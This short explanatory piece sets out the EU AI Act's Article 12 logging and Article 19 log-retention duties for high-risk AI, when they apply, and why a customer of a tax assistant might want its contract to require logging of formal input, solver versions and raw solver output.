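The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but this duty doesn't apply yet. Under the current text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system once it is in use.

This duty applies from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI under Annex I, which lists product safety laws. An amending regulation that postponed the high-risk duties entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers also have a separate duty under Article 19 to retain the logs, which starts on December 2, 2027 for Annex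 III systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including log retention and monitoring requirement*.

A company with a tax assistant would first have to decide whether its product counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Even if it does, the Act's logging rule, Article 12, doesn't specifically mention formal input, solver versions or raw solver output. A company could arguably comply with logs that lack the detail needed to replay a run, so a customer who wants an audit should have the contract require that all three be logged.
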